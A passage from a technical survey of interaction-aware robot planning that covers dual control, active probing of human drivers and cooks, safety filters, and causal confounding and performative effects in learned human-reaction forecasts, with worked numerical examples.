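The first term penalises distance from the person's goal, the second penalises effort, and the third penalises being close to the robot. The *danger-awareness coefficient* κ is 1 for a person who cares about the third term and 0 for one who doesn't. The model is a human-in-isolation model when κ = 0 and a reaction model when κ = 1, so the robot's belief about κ determines how much it relies on the person to react.

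The robot updates this belief with Bayes' rule. In the tests, it assumes that a person takes the best action half the time and otherwise picks at random from 25 velocities, so the best action has a probability of 52 percent and every other action has 2 percent. Suppose the robot is close enough that a concerned person would sidestep, while an unconcerned one would walk straight on. If the robot initially gives a 50 percent probability that the person is concerned, one step straight ahead lowers it to about 4 percent. If the robot is so far away that both kinds of person would walk straight on, the same step leaves the probability at 50 percent.

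Fast learning can mislead the robot. If an unconcerned person happens to veer aside, the robot's estimate of the probability that they are concerned rises to 96 percent, and the robot may then plan on a reaction that doesn't come. The planner allows for remaining doubt by keeping the probability of a collision at each future moment below 5 percent.

In a test with a small wheeled robot and a walking person, the robot's path scored 62 percent worse on Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's index when the person was unconcerned. The index adds up squared distances from the robot's goal, so delays and detours both worsen the score. The result comes from a single scenario and doesn't show how often the robot misjudges people.

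Inferring that someone won't react only helps if the robot can still act on that inference. SLIDE looks for plans that leave a safe way out. In one run with the stubborn person, the robot first tried to get them to switch objects, then stopped after a few time steps and took a different bottle. Pandya and colleagues suggest going further and handing control to the worst-case planner when the predictions no longer match the person's behavior.

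A robot can wait for a reaction only while it still has time to get out of the way. Suppose the robot in the corridor can move sideways at 0.5 metres per second and needs to move 75 centimetres if the person doesn't give way. That takes 1.5 seconds, in which the two come 3 metres closer. If the robot also needs half a second to decide that the person isn't reacting, it has to start watching for a reaction by the time they are 4 metres apart. People react much less strongly at that distance than close up, so the robot will often move over for someone who would have stepped aside a second later. A robot that can move sideways twice as fast can wait until they are 2.5 metres apart, when more of the people who will react have started to.

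## The case for acting in order to learn the reaction

A robot that waits to see whether a person will react uses up time that it may need to get out of the way. It could instead prompt a reaction early. In the corridor, the robot might drift half a metre towards the north wall while the person is still six metres away. Someone watching the robot will probably edge south, but someone looking at a phone won't. The robot then knows more about the person while it still has room to give way.

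Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, set out the theory of such actions, called dual control, in 1960. The best action for learning isn't always the best one for the task. The drift north is a useful experiment, but it takes the robot away from its preferred side for passing.

### The belief becomes part of the state

An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both what will happen and what the controller will know. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, use this idea to distinguish two kinds of policy. A passively adaptive policy learns from whatever it observes. An actively adaptive policy also accounts for later observations, so it can choose an action for the information it will reveal. A corridor robot that updates its belief and replans after every step is still just passively adaptive if each plan treats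 the current belief as fixed.

To plan actively, the robot has to include its belief in the state. The lowest expected cost from step $k$ onwards then depends on both the physical situation $x$ and the belief $b$:

$$V_k(x, b) = \min_{u_R}\Big\{ \ell(x, u_R) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x', b')\big] \Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the immediate cost of the robot's action $u_R$, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the situation and the belief one step later, after the person has responded and the robot has applied Bayes' rule. Since $b'$ depends on $u_R$, an action with a slightly higher immediate cost can lower the total cost by leaving the robot better informed. Hu and Fisac point out that a robot following the solution probes only as far as probing improves its expected performance. A probe has no value if no possible response would change what the robot does next.

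Hu and Fisac also give a formal test. An action has a dual effect if it can change the variance (or a higher central moment) of a hidden quantity, or the entropy of a hidden category. The corridor model passes this test because the robot's distance determines how precisely it can estimate the reaction strength $b$.

### Why certainty-equivalent planning never probes on purpose

If a system is linear, its noise is Gaussian and its costs are quadratic, a certainty-equivalent planner loses nothing by treating its best estimate as the truth. The size of the estimation error doesn't depend on the control, so probing has no benefit. The best policy inserts the estimated state into the formula that would be optimal for a known state.

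Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 theorem stated that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when the control has no dual effect on the variance. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one half of the proof and built a counterexample. Their controller periodically learns only whether the state is positive or negative. This reading is most informative when the state is centred on zero, which is where the certainty-equivalent control keeps it. The control does have a dual effect, but deliberate probing adds nothing because the certainty-equivalent control already produces the most informative readings.

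With people, the ordinary action can also be the worst experiment. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a small numerical case that shows what happens then:

$$x(k+1) = 0.7\,x(k) + b\,u(k) + 3.5 + v(k)$$

The controller has two moves, $u(0)$ and $u(1)$, to keep $x$ near zero, with a small penalty for effort. The noise is $v$. The value of $b$ is unknown and equally likely to be negative or positive, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5.

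A certainty-equivalent controller assumes that $b$ is 0, which would mean its control has no effect, so it sets $u(0)$ to zero. The next value of $x$ then carries no information about $b$, so the controller applies no control at the second step either. Its average cost is 24.1. The best first move is 1.67, which lowers the average cost to 17.6 because the controller can use the direction in which $x$ moves to push the right way at the second step. An approximate dual controller had an average cost of 18.7. Three other controllers, all more elaborate than the certainty-equivalent one, also set $u(0)$ to zero and had an average cost of 24.1.

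A corridor robot can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it believes that people are as likely to hurry past it as to slow down. Its best estimate of $b$ is then zero, which would mean that the person doesn't react to it. If it also has some small reason to keep its distance, it will stay away and keep that estimate no matter how long it watches.

Bar-Shalom and Tse's other six cases are less favourable to probing. The controllers all had some reason to act, and they learned about $b$ by accident. In the first of these cases, certainty equivalence scored 18.16, where lower is better, and the optimum was 17.23. A controller that allowed for its uncertainty but never planned to learn scored 17.24, slightly better than the approximate dual controller's 17.35.

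Uncertainty also gives a controller a reason to act less. If $b$ is poorly known, a large control has an unpredictable result, and the optimal first move in that case was 1.63 instead of the certainty-equivalent 2.53. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this effect *caution*, and it outweighed probing in all six cases. Deliberate probing was most valuable when the robot would have learned nothing from its usual behaviour.

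### What a probe is worth in a merge

A merging example with made-up numbers illustrates the value of a probe. A robot car has to merge in front of a driver who is either cautious or aggressive, and it assigns each possibility a probability of 50 percent. Going ahead has a reward of +10 if the driver is cautious and −20 if the driver is aggressive, while waiting has a reward of 0. The expected reward of going ahead is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot waits.

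Now let the robot first nudge towards the lane line. A cautious driver brakes in response with probability 0.8, and an aggressive one with probability 0.2. Half of all nudges lead to braking, and after braking the robot's belief that the driver is cautious is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Going ahead is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4. If the driver doesn't brake, the belief falls to 0.2 and the robot waits. The plan "nudge, then go only if the driver brakes" is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Without the nudge, the robot would have waited and received 0, so the nudge is worth 2 before subtracting any penalty for nudging. Perfect knowledge of the driver would have been worth 5.

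The risk of a crash could easily cancel that gain. If one in 25 of the nudges that fail to slow the driver led to a crash with a penalty of 100, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.04 × 100 = 2, and waiting would be just as good.

A certainty-equivalent planner would assume that the driver is whichever type is more likely. If the probability that the driver is cautious were 55 percent, it would go ahead, for an average payoff of −3.5. If the probability were 45 percent, it would wait, without finding out whether the driver would have let it in.

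The value of the nudge depends on the robot's starting belief, because the nudge helps only if the response can change the robot's decision. The last column of the table gives the average reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely.

| Initial probability that the driver is cautious | Best payoff without the nudge | Best payoff with the nudge | Value of the nudge | Uncertainty removed |
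|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.28 bits |
| 70% | 1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.24 bits |
| 90% | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.10 bits |

At 20 percent, the robot waits even if the driver brakes, and at 90 percent it goes whether or not the driver brakes. In both cases the nudge gives the robot information but doesn't change its decision, so it has no practical value. The nudge is most useful near 67 percent, where going and waiting are equally good under these payoffs.

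### Why the exact solution is out of reach

The merge example has one probe and one decision, but a real encounter has dozens of steps. The robot would need the value $V$ for every combination of situation and belief. For the eight-dimensional state of two cars, a grid with 20 points per dimension has about 26 billion cells. A bell-shaped belief about two continuous traits adds five dimensions (two means, two variances and a covariance), for a total of about $8 \times 10^{16}$ cells.

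Searching forwards from the present situation doesn't avoid the problem. If the robot has ten possible actions at each step and the person has five possible responses, each step can go 50 ways, and ten steps can go about $10^{17}$ ways. To choose each action, the robot also has to average over the possible responses, each of which would leave it with a different belief. Hu and Fisac note that even a belief that starts with a simple shape soon loses it, because people's responses don't follow a bell curve. Practical planners therefore use approximations.

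### Adding a bonus for information

One approximation keeps an ordinary planner and pays it to learn. Sadigh and colleagues took this approach in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), which they later tried out on human drivers' responses. Hu and Fisac write the bonus as

$$\lambda\,\big(H(b_k) - H(b_{k+1})\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the belief and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. Methods of this kind are *explicit*, because the designer adds the incentive to probe by hand.

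The merge shows why λ is hard to choose. A value of about 7.2 makes the bonus equal the true value of the nudge at 50 percent. With that λ, though, the robot would accept a loss of up to 1.3 to make a worthless nudge at 20 percent, and up to 0.75 at 90 percent. At 70 percent it would value the nudge at 1.7, half its true value. Entropy measures how much the robot learns about the driver, whether or not that knowledge affects the merge.

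A bonus for gathering information does help when the planner looks only a short way ahead. If the merge is four seconds away and the plan covers two, the plan ends before knowing the driver's type becomes useful. Without a bonus, the robot would have no incentive to learn it.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, use a related incentive that makes their robot car favour the actions it expects to change its belief the most. In their simulation, a human-driven car follows the robot car. Both start at 20 metres per second, but the human driver prefers 25. A robot that only watched estimated after 50 seconds that the driver's preferred speed was most likely 19.86 metres per second, because its own car was keeping the driver from going faster. A robot that alternated five seconds of watching with five of probing estimated 23.56.

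The difference would have changed what the robot did next. The robot was meant to get fast drivers to move to the inner lane by slowing down in front of them near a gap. It counted drivers as fast above 23 metres per second, so the passive robot would have left this driver alone. The result comes from a single simulated driver, but it shows that a probe can uncover intrinsic behaviour too. The driver's preferred speed did not depend on the robot, but the robot's position had hidden it.

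Some planners reward influence and information together. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) give their car an entropy bonus and a second incentive to guide the encounter towards safer, more cooperative behaviour. The bonus rewards information about both the driver's intention, such as yielding, and how the driver carries it out, such as braking gradually or suddenly. A limit on the average cost of the worst outcomes restrains both incentives. Combining them can make a response harder to interpret, because a driver who yields to a strong push may be cooperative or may have had no choice.

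### Carrying the belief through the plan

Hu and Fisac's planner is *implicit*, meaning that it has no information bonus. It approximates the cost calculation, and the value of probing comes out of that calculation, as the value of 2 did in the merge.

The planner builds a *scenario tree*, starting from the present situation and belief. The tree branches into a few samples of what the person might be like and how they might respond. At the end of each branch, the planner computes the updated belief given that response, then branches again. Each branching point has its own robot action, so the robot can plan to proceed after one response and wait after another.

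In Hu and Fisac's scenario tree, the branches and their probabilities depend on the robot's planned actions, whereas in an ordinary tree they stay fixed while the planner searches for good actions. If the planner tries a stronger nudge, the predicted responses of cautious and aggressive drivers differ more, so later beliefs become more certain and later decisions improve. The optimiser compares this improvement with the nudge's disadvantages. To keep the calculation manageable, Hu and Fisac approximate people's responses with bell curves, which gives the belief updates a simple formula.

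With six samples at every step, the tree has 36 branches after two steps and nearly 47,000 after six, so Hu and Fisac stop branching early. In their illustration, the robot plans to learn during the first two steps, and for the next four it follows a separate plan on each branch without expecting to learn anything more.

They tested the planner with simulated drivers who varied in how attentive they were and which lane they preferred. In one run, the robot car approached the other car along the middle of the road. This position drew a response that showed which lane the driver preferred, and it left the robot room to go either way. When the driver's preference switched from the right lane to the left after six seconds, the robot turned sharply right and passed safely, while all the planners without a dual effect crashed.

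In another run, the robot overtook a driver in six seconds. A planner that inferred the driver's strategy only by watching was still behind after ten seconds because it hadn't detected that the driver was willing to make room. Over repeated runs, the explicit planner also kept collisions low, but its driving costs were consistently higher than the implicit planner's, even after Hu and Fisac tuned its bonus.

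The test favored the planner, however, because the simulated drivers came from the same game-solving method that the planner used to predict them. With its boldest settings, the planner's collision rate stayed below 15 percent, but that is far too high for a real road. Hu and Fisac treated safety as a penalty in the plan and didn't add a safety filter.

Planning was also too slow, taking about 0.48 seconds per plan on a desktop computer when the simulation moved in steps of 0.2 seconds. With three people to predict, a plan took four seconds. The explicit planner was no faster, so the bonus saved design effort but not computing time.

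### Probing with a safety filter, and against a bluff

A safety filter can interrupt a probe before the person has time to respond. Suppose the filter cancels a quarter of the nudges in the merge, and each cancellation yields no information and incurs a penalty of 3 for hard braking. The value of a nudge falls from 2 to 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. If the filter cancels half of them, the value is −0.5. A planner that doesn't model the filter would still assign each nudge a value of 2.

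In *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), the planner anticipates these interventions. It accounts for the chance that an unlikely human action will trigger the filter, and for the penalty of the emergency manoeuvre that would follow. It can then choose a slightly slower approach that is less likely to end in hard braking. In simulated driving with recorded human trajectories from Waymo's public dataset, it outperformed a planner that inferred people's intentions in the same way but ignored the filter. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the robot, so the test evaluates anticipating the filter but gives little evidence about probing.

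SHARP has no dual effect. Hu, Fisac and colleagues combined dual control with anticipation of the filter in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (2024). Anticipating the filter steers the robot towards probes that it can finish. Successful probes can also reduce later interventions by the filter, because a robot that has learned what the other driver is like is less likely to end up in an emergency.

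A probe can also mislead the robot if the person behaves differently from the robot's model of them. Suppose aggressive drivers learn to tap their brakes to lure the robot forward, and so brake after a nudge as often as cautious drivers do. The robot then can't use braking to tell the two types apart. If it still uses the old probabilities, it will raise its belief that a braking driver is cautious to 0.8 and go ahead, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = −4 instead of the 2 it expected.

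*Deception Game* (2023) treats this as a safety problem. It describes a worst-case game whose state includes the robot's belief, as in Hu's belief-space filter. A human action can therefore be harmful because it leaves the robot with a false belief, even if it brings nobody closer at the time. The robot trains against a simulated adversary with reinforcement learning. In the merge, such a robot might still nudge, but in a way that left it able to drop back if the braking turned out to be a bluff.

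### When to stop probing

A driver whose type is already clear doesn't need another nudge. In Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, a robot car makes this transition gradually, without a fixed schedule or a threshold. Its planner keeps track of a quantity called *clarity*:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the robot's belief about a single number that places the driver on a scale from cooperative to aggressive. Clarity, $C$, is close to 0 when the robot knows almost nothing about the driver and reaches 1 when it is certain. For each plan, the robot predicts how its movements would change the quality of its observations, and therefore how clarity would rise over the next few seconds. The plan's cost includes a penalty proportional to $1 - C$.

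The penalty shrinks as the robot learns, and so does the benefit of each further observation. An observation that cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67. An equally precise observation when the variance is already 0.25 cuts it to 0.20 and raises clarity from 0.80 to 0.83. The robot will therefore accept five times as much extra driving cost for the early observation. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in any one plan, the extra driving cost of probing can't exceed the weight of the penalty multiplied by $1 - C$, apart from errors made by the optimiser.

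Clarity also determines how much room the robot leaves. The planner looks at the worst 5 percent of possible outcomes and requires their average safety margin to be at least

$$h_{\text{safe}} + c\,\sigma^2$$

where $h_{\text{safe}}$ is the basic margin and $c$ is a constant. When the robot knows little about the driver, it has the most to gain from probing and also has to keep the largest margin. In one of the simulated intersections, the car began with a nearly even belief about the driver and edged forwards. After 1.3 seconds its belief had shifted towards an aggressive driver, and it completed the crossing at 5.5 seconds with a smaller allowance for doubt.

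In Hu and Fisac's terms, this is an explicit method, since the designer chooses the weight on clarity. The incentive to probe fades only when the robot is sure about the driver, so an unsure robot would still accept a slightly worse plan to find out the driver's type, even if it would go ahead whatever the type.

#### The simulation results

Wang and colleagues compared their planner with four others in lane merges and at intersections without traffic lights, using 500 runs per method in each scenario. Their planner succeeded in 94.6 percent of the merges and 93.2 percent of the crossings, and collided in 1.2 and 1.4 percent. The next-best planner, which also probes, finished faster and succeeded in 92.6 and 91.6 percent. Differences in success rate that small could easily be due to chance over 500 runs.

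The researchers then removed parts of their own planner and ran 2,880 simulations under varied conditions, including poor visibility.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time | Final clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s | 0.61 |
| Fixed safety margins | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s | 0.58 |
| Probing without adaptive margins | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s | 0.72 |
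| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s | 0.85 |

The full planner had far fewer collisions than the certainty-equivalent one, but it is unclear how much of this is due to probing, because the certainty-equivalent version neither probes nor keeps extra distance when in doubt. The version with fixed margins had the fewest collisions even though it learned the least about the driver, so caution alone can account for the improvement in safety. The fixed-margin version took 41 percent longer than the full planner, which suggests that the main benefit of learning was speed.

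A fifth version, with adaptive margins but no incentive to probe, would have separated the two effects. That robot would still learn something by accident, as Bar-Shalom and Tse's controllers did, and could relax its margins as it learned. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the time saved depends on deliberate probing.

The results also depend on several assumptions. Every simulation had only two vehicles, and the driver's trait stayed fixed during the encounter. The proofs assume that the robot's variance correctly reflects how wrong its estimate might be. A real driver may start out patient and become annoyed after the second nudge. By then the robot would have high clarity, so it would have stopped probing and reduced its margin just as its estimate went out of date.

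The planner was also too slow for real traffic. It took an average of 0.32 seconds per plan in the merges and 0.65 seconds at the intersections, while the simulation moved in steps of 0.1 seconds.

### Steering a person to a revealing choice

A nudge in traffic always carries some risk, but in shared tasks a robot can sometimes learn a person's goal just by doing helpful things in the right order. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would do different things next.

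The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a collection of ways in which someone might pursue it. These give a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over the person's next action for each goal $i$. The robot measures how much the distributions differ in a situation $s$ by adding up a distance $D$ over all pairs of goals:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

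A situation is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold. In one example, a person and a robot have put out ingredients that could make either a salad or a stew. While there are still shared ingredients to fetch, the person's next action may give no information about the meal. Once everything is out, the person has to put the kale into the bowl or the pan, and either choice reveals which meal they are making.

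The robot can make this moment come sooner. It takes turns with the person, and neither can repeat an action that either has already done. If the robot does the jobs that most recipes share, such as fetching water or a spoon, the person has fewer of them left to do and has to move on to something specific. The robot looks four moves ahead and scores each sequence on how useful its actions would be across the possible recipes and on how much it would reveal.

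#### The cooking results

Ghose and colleagues tested this with 30 recipes and simulated cooks. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a wrong move. The pair needed 0.70 extra steps with the full method, 7.02 with a method adapted from Sadigh and colleagues' information bonus, and 11.0 with one that inferred the goal without steering the person. They needed 9.46 extra steps with an earlier version of critical decision points, which ignored what the pair had already done. With the full method, wrong guesses typically stopped about halfway through the meal.

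The robot with the information bonus did badly because it would take actions that changed its belief even if they were useless for the person's meal. In a test on a real robot, it fetched an onion while helping to make a smoothie. With the full method, most of the informative actions were also useful, so probing took almost no extra effort. When Ghose and colleagues kept only the preference for widely useful actions, the robot still predicted goals well but wasted more steps, because it kept putting off the specific jobs the meal required.

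The robot's goal predictor was trained on data generated from the same recipe structures that the simulated cooks followed, which probably made their goals easier to predict than those of real cooks. On the physical robot, the method needed one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. These figures come from single trials of each recipe, with one of the researchers as the cook.

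#### Getting out of the way in order to learn

The cook's choice of meal doesn't depend on the robot, so the uncertainty about it is intrinsic. The robot's actions still affect how soon it can resolve that uncertainty, because they change which choices the person faces. This is another exception to the rule that a robot can learn someone's habits from anywhere. The rule held for Pandya and Liu's simulated person, who followed a force law towards a goal. A robot can't distinguish two goals that lie in the same direction until the paths to them separate.

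A game of hide-and-seek shows that a robot may also have to remove its own influence to learn a person's plan. The robot tries to catch a hider who is following one of several routes, but it doesn't know which one and can see only part of the map. If the hider spots the robot, the hider evades it and returns to the route once out of sight. The evasion is a reaction to the robot, so watching it reveals little about the route.

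Ghose and colleagues' seeker exploits this by showing itself briefly, so that the hider flees towards a place where the possible routes separate. The seeker then moves out of view, the hider resumes the original route, and the seeker sees which way the hider turns. A seeker that closed in whenever it saw the hider kept triggering evasions, which made its estimate of the route inaccurate.

The steering seeker was fastest in all four simulated environments. In a real room with small wheeled robots, it caught the hider in 27 moves on average, compared with 51 for the seeker that closed in and 66 for one that explored at random. One of the researchers controlled the hider and followed a route from the robot's list, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against someone who invents a new plan.

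The method relies on that list in the kitchen as well, and it assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the goal change. Its robot keeps several versions of the person's recent actions, each leaving out different steps that may no longer matter, and checks whether any known recipe could explain at least one version. If someone making a salad picks up chocolate and no recipe fits any more, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then looks for past steps that could still be useful and again does the jobs that many recipes share, so that the person's next action reveals the new goal. However, if the old and new recipes share many steps, the person may take several of them before the robot can detect the change.

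## Whether recorded behaviour shows how people will react to the robot

Most learned reaction models are trained on recordings of people driving or walking near one another. A planner using such a model substitutes its own candidate plan for one person's path and treats the resulting forecast as the effect of carrying out that plan. Tolstaya and colleagues regard these conditional forecasts as fundamental to planning in interactive traffic. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, consider them risky because the people in the recordings chose their paths partly in response to those around them, whereas the robot would impose its own path.

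### A merge that has no effect

Suppose engineers have recorded 100 encounters in which one driver wanted to merge ahead of another. In 50 of them the other driver had already begun to slow down. The merging drivers noticed this and went ahead in 45 of those 50 encounters, but in only 5 of the rest. The other driver yields 90 percent of the time if they were already slowing and 10 percent of the time if they weren't, whatever the merging car does. Among the recorded merges, the share of drivers who yielded is

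$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}) = \frac{45 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.1}{50} = 0.82$$

The same calculation gives 0.18 for the encounters in which the first driver held back. A planner using these figures would estimate that merging raises the chance of the other driver yielding from 18 to 82 percent, when merging has no effect.

If a robot merges every time, half the drivers it meets will already be slowing, so

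$$P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{merge})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$$

The $do$ notation comes from the theory of causality and marks an action that someone imposes rather than observes. Both formulas average over the same two groups of drivers. The conditional formula weights them 90 to 10, as they occurred among recorded merges, and the interventional formula weights them 50 to 50, as they occur on the road. If a successful merge has a value of 10 and a merge in front of a driver who doesn't yield has a value of −20, a robot using the conditional formula expects to gain 4.6 per merge but loses 5 on average.

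Statisticians call the slowing a *confounder* because it affects both whether the first driver merges and whether the second yields. This resembles the identifiability problem in closed-loop data, where the recorded driver plays the role of the controller.

### Forecasts that use the end of the plan

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would get there first. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and cross first. Simulated drivers give way if the other car would arrive sooner, and they reassess this every fifth of a second.

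The researchers made the conditional forecast by letting the driver model control both cars and estimating what the human did in cases where the robot's car happened to follow the planned path. In this forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan regardless of what the human did, the human sometimes tried to pass first, and the cars could collide. Even humans who yielded began to slow much later than in the forecast.

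The conditional forecast is too optimistic because a driver in the robot's position would rarely keep accelerating unless the other car had dropped back. The end of the robot's path is therefore evidence about what the human did at the beginning. Tang and colleagues say the forecast describes a human who knows the robot's plan in advance. Sadigh and colleagues explicitly made that assumption in their best-response planner, but a conditional predictor can learn it from the data even if nobody intended it to.

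They looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a prediction model that can take the robot's plan as an input, using a public set of driving recordings called nuScenes. They divided the robot's six-second path into three equal parts and used *Shapley values* to measure how much each part improved the first two seconds of the forecast for other road users. A Shapley value averages the improvement from adding one part over all combinations of the others. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, because people can't react to something the robot hasn't done yet, but these parts supplied between 37 and 41 percent of the improvement, depending on the measure of accuracy. When the researchers blocked the connection that passed a summary of the whole plan to the forecast, the contribution of the later parts fell to almost zero.

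The improvement averaged only about 2.4 centimetres for the whole plan over those two seconds. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter mainly in highly interactive situations, which make up a small proportion of traffic. They did not test either version in a planner, so the experiment shows that the leak exists but not how many collisions it would cause.

The faulty version does better on ordinary accuracy tests. On a measure of how much probability the forecast gave the true path, the original Trajectron++ improved by 13.4 percent over a model that received no plan, and the corrected version by only 4.8 percent. The two versions had about the same position errors. A recording contains only the path that the first car took, so such a test can't show how well either version predicts responses to a different plan.

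*MotionLM* avoids the leak by forecasting in half-second steps, in which each road user's next movement depends only on what everyone has done so far. With this conditioning, its main accuracy score was 3.7 percent higher than for marginal forecasts. Giving the model the other car's whole future path raised the gain to 8.2 percent, but many of the extra correct forecasts made no sense as reactions. Suppose a self-driving car has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind usually moves off because the one in front has done so. A model given the self-driving car's whole plan can therefore forecast that the front car will move if the self-driving car does, and the self-driving car may then drive into it.

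However, forecasting in steps doesn't remove a hidden confounder. Suppose the model for the 100 merges has no information about whether the other driver is slowing. Once the robot's plan starts to cross the lane line, the model treats this as evidence that the other driver is slowing, because that was usually the case in the recordings. The following steps forecast an 82 percent chance that the driver will yield, as before. *MotionLM* acknowledges that unobserved confounders remain and does not claim that its model captures cause and effect.

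This limitation also applies to newer planners. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that conditional forecasts can make a planner too aggressive. Their planner forecasts step by step and draws several possible responses to each plan, to expose the risk that someone won't yield. In the merging example, the samples would reflect the 18 percent of drivers who did not yield to recorded merges. But 50 percent would not yield to the robot, and drawing more samples from the same model would not correct the estimate.

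### Better inputs and varied actions

Confounding disappears if the model's inputs include everything relevant that the recorded drivers were responding to. If the merging model's inputs include whether the other driver is slowing, it will forecast a 90 percent chance of yielding when the driver is slowing and 10 percent otherwise. Both forecasts remain correct when the robot forces a merge. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* makes a version of this argument for including the history of the encounter in the model's inputs.

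Partial information can leave a large error in the cases that matter most. Suppose the robot's sensors correctly detect whether a driver is slowing 80 percent of the time, while the recorded drivers could judge this more reliably.

| What the robot's sensors indicate | Forecast chance of yielding, given a merge | Actual chance if the robot forces a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is slowing | 88% | 74% |
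| Driver is not slowing | 65% | 26% |

The forecast is 39 percentage points too high for drivers who don't appear to be slowing, compared with 32 points when the model had no information about slowing. If a recorded driver merged when the sensors showed no slowing, the sensors had probably missed the other driver slowing down. The model learns this association, but a merge by the robot is not evidence that the sensors missed anything.

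A more reliable remedy is to collect data in which the robot's action does not depend on the situation. If a coin toss had decided each merge, half the merges would have been in front of drivers who were already slowing, and the conditional forecast would have been 50 percent. Randomising real merges would be reckless, but a robot could choose at random between safe manoeuvres, such as moving towards the lane line now or a second later. A hundred such trials would measure a 50 percent response rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. However, they would show only how people respond to those small movements, so a planner would still have to extrapolate to a full merge.

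The 1,105 lane-swapping trials behind *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* give only partial evidence of how one driver's actions affect the other's, because the researchers varied the starting positions and speeds but let each driver choose actions in response to the other. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) sensibly limits what designers may claim from such data. They can use a model to compare the likely results of several plans, but to attribute the differences to the plans, they have to state their causal assumptions.

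### What happens after deployment

A model that is accurate on the recorded encounters can still make wrong forecasts once a robot uses it, because the robot will create situations that the recordings lack. Human drivers rarely try to merge in front of someone who isn't slowing, so every forecast of that kind is based on just five of the 100 encounters. Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for plans that are unlike anything in the training data, so that a planner can't choose a plan because the model's forecast for it is wrong.

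Retraining the model on the robot's own encounters can reinforce the original mistake. Suppose a safety filter lets the robot merge only when the other driver is already slowing. As a result, drivers yield after 90 percent of the merges in the robot's logs. If engineers retrain the model on those logs, still without the driver's speed as an input, its forecast will rise from 82 to 90 percent, even though a forced merge would still succeed only half the time.

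In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues developed the theory of *performative prediction*, which concerns models that influence the outcomes they predict. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies it to robots that plan around others who react to them. The earlier corridor example shows how behaviour can stabilise as a robot is repeatedly retrained. Each side predicts how far the other will move aside, subtracts that from a metre, and moves three quarters of the remainder. A robot trained on people in empty corridors expects the person not to move aside, so it moves 75 centimetres, and the person moves 19. After retraining on such encounters, the robot expects the person to move 19 centimetres, so it moves 61, and the person moves 29. If the retraining continues, both end up moving 43 centimetres.

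The human-in-isolation forecast is now exactly right, although the model still leaves out the robot's influence. The forecast would be wrong if the robot moved differently, since the person would move further if the robot moved less. Engineers can't detect this from the final round's data alone, but they could from the earlier rounds, because the robot's movement differed between them. Engineers who discard old data as out of date may therefore lose their best evidence about how people react to the robot.

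The process settles in this example because each round closes 44 percent of the remaining gap. The robot's response to the forecast and the person's response to the robot each have a sensitivity of 0.75, so the fraction of the gap left after each round is their product, 0.56. Binny and Dixit prove a similar result for their own planner, which converges if the product of two such sensitivities is below 1. If both sides overreact, each update can make the next forecast worse.

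People may also change how they react to a robot over repeated encounters. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) notes that a driver who slows down the first few times a robot car merges may later learn to speed up and block it. A forecast based on recordings of first encounters would then be wrong for later ones.

### Error bounds that change the errors

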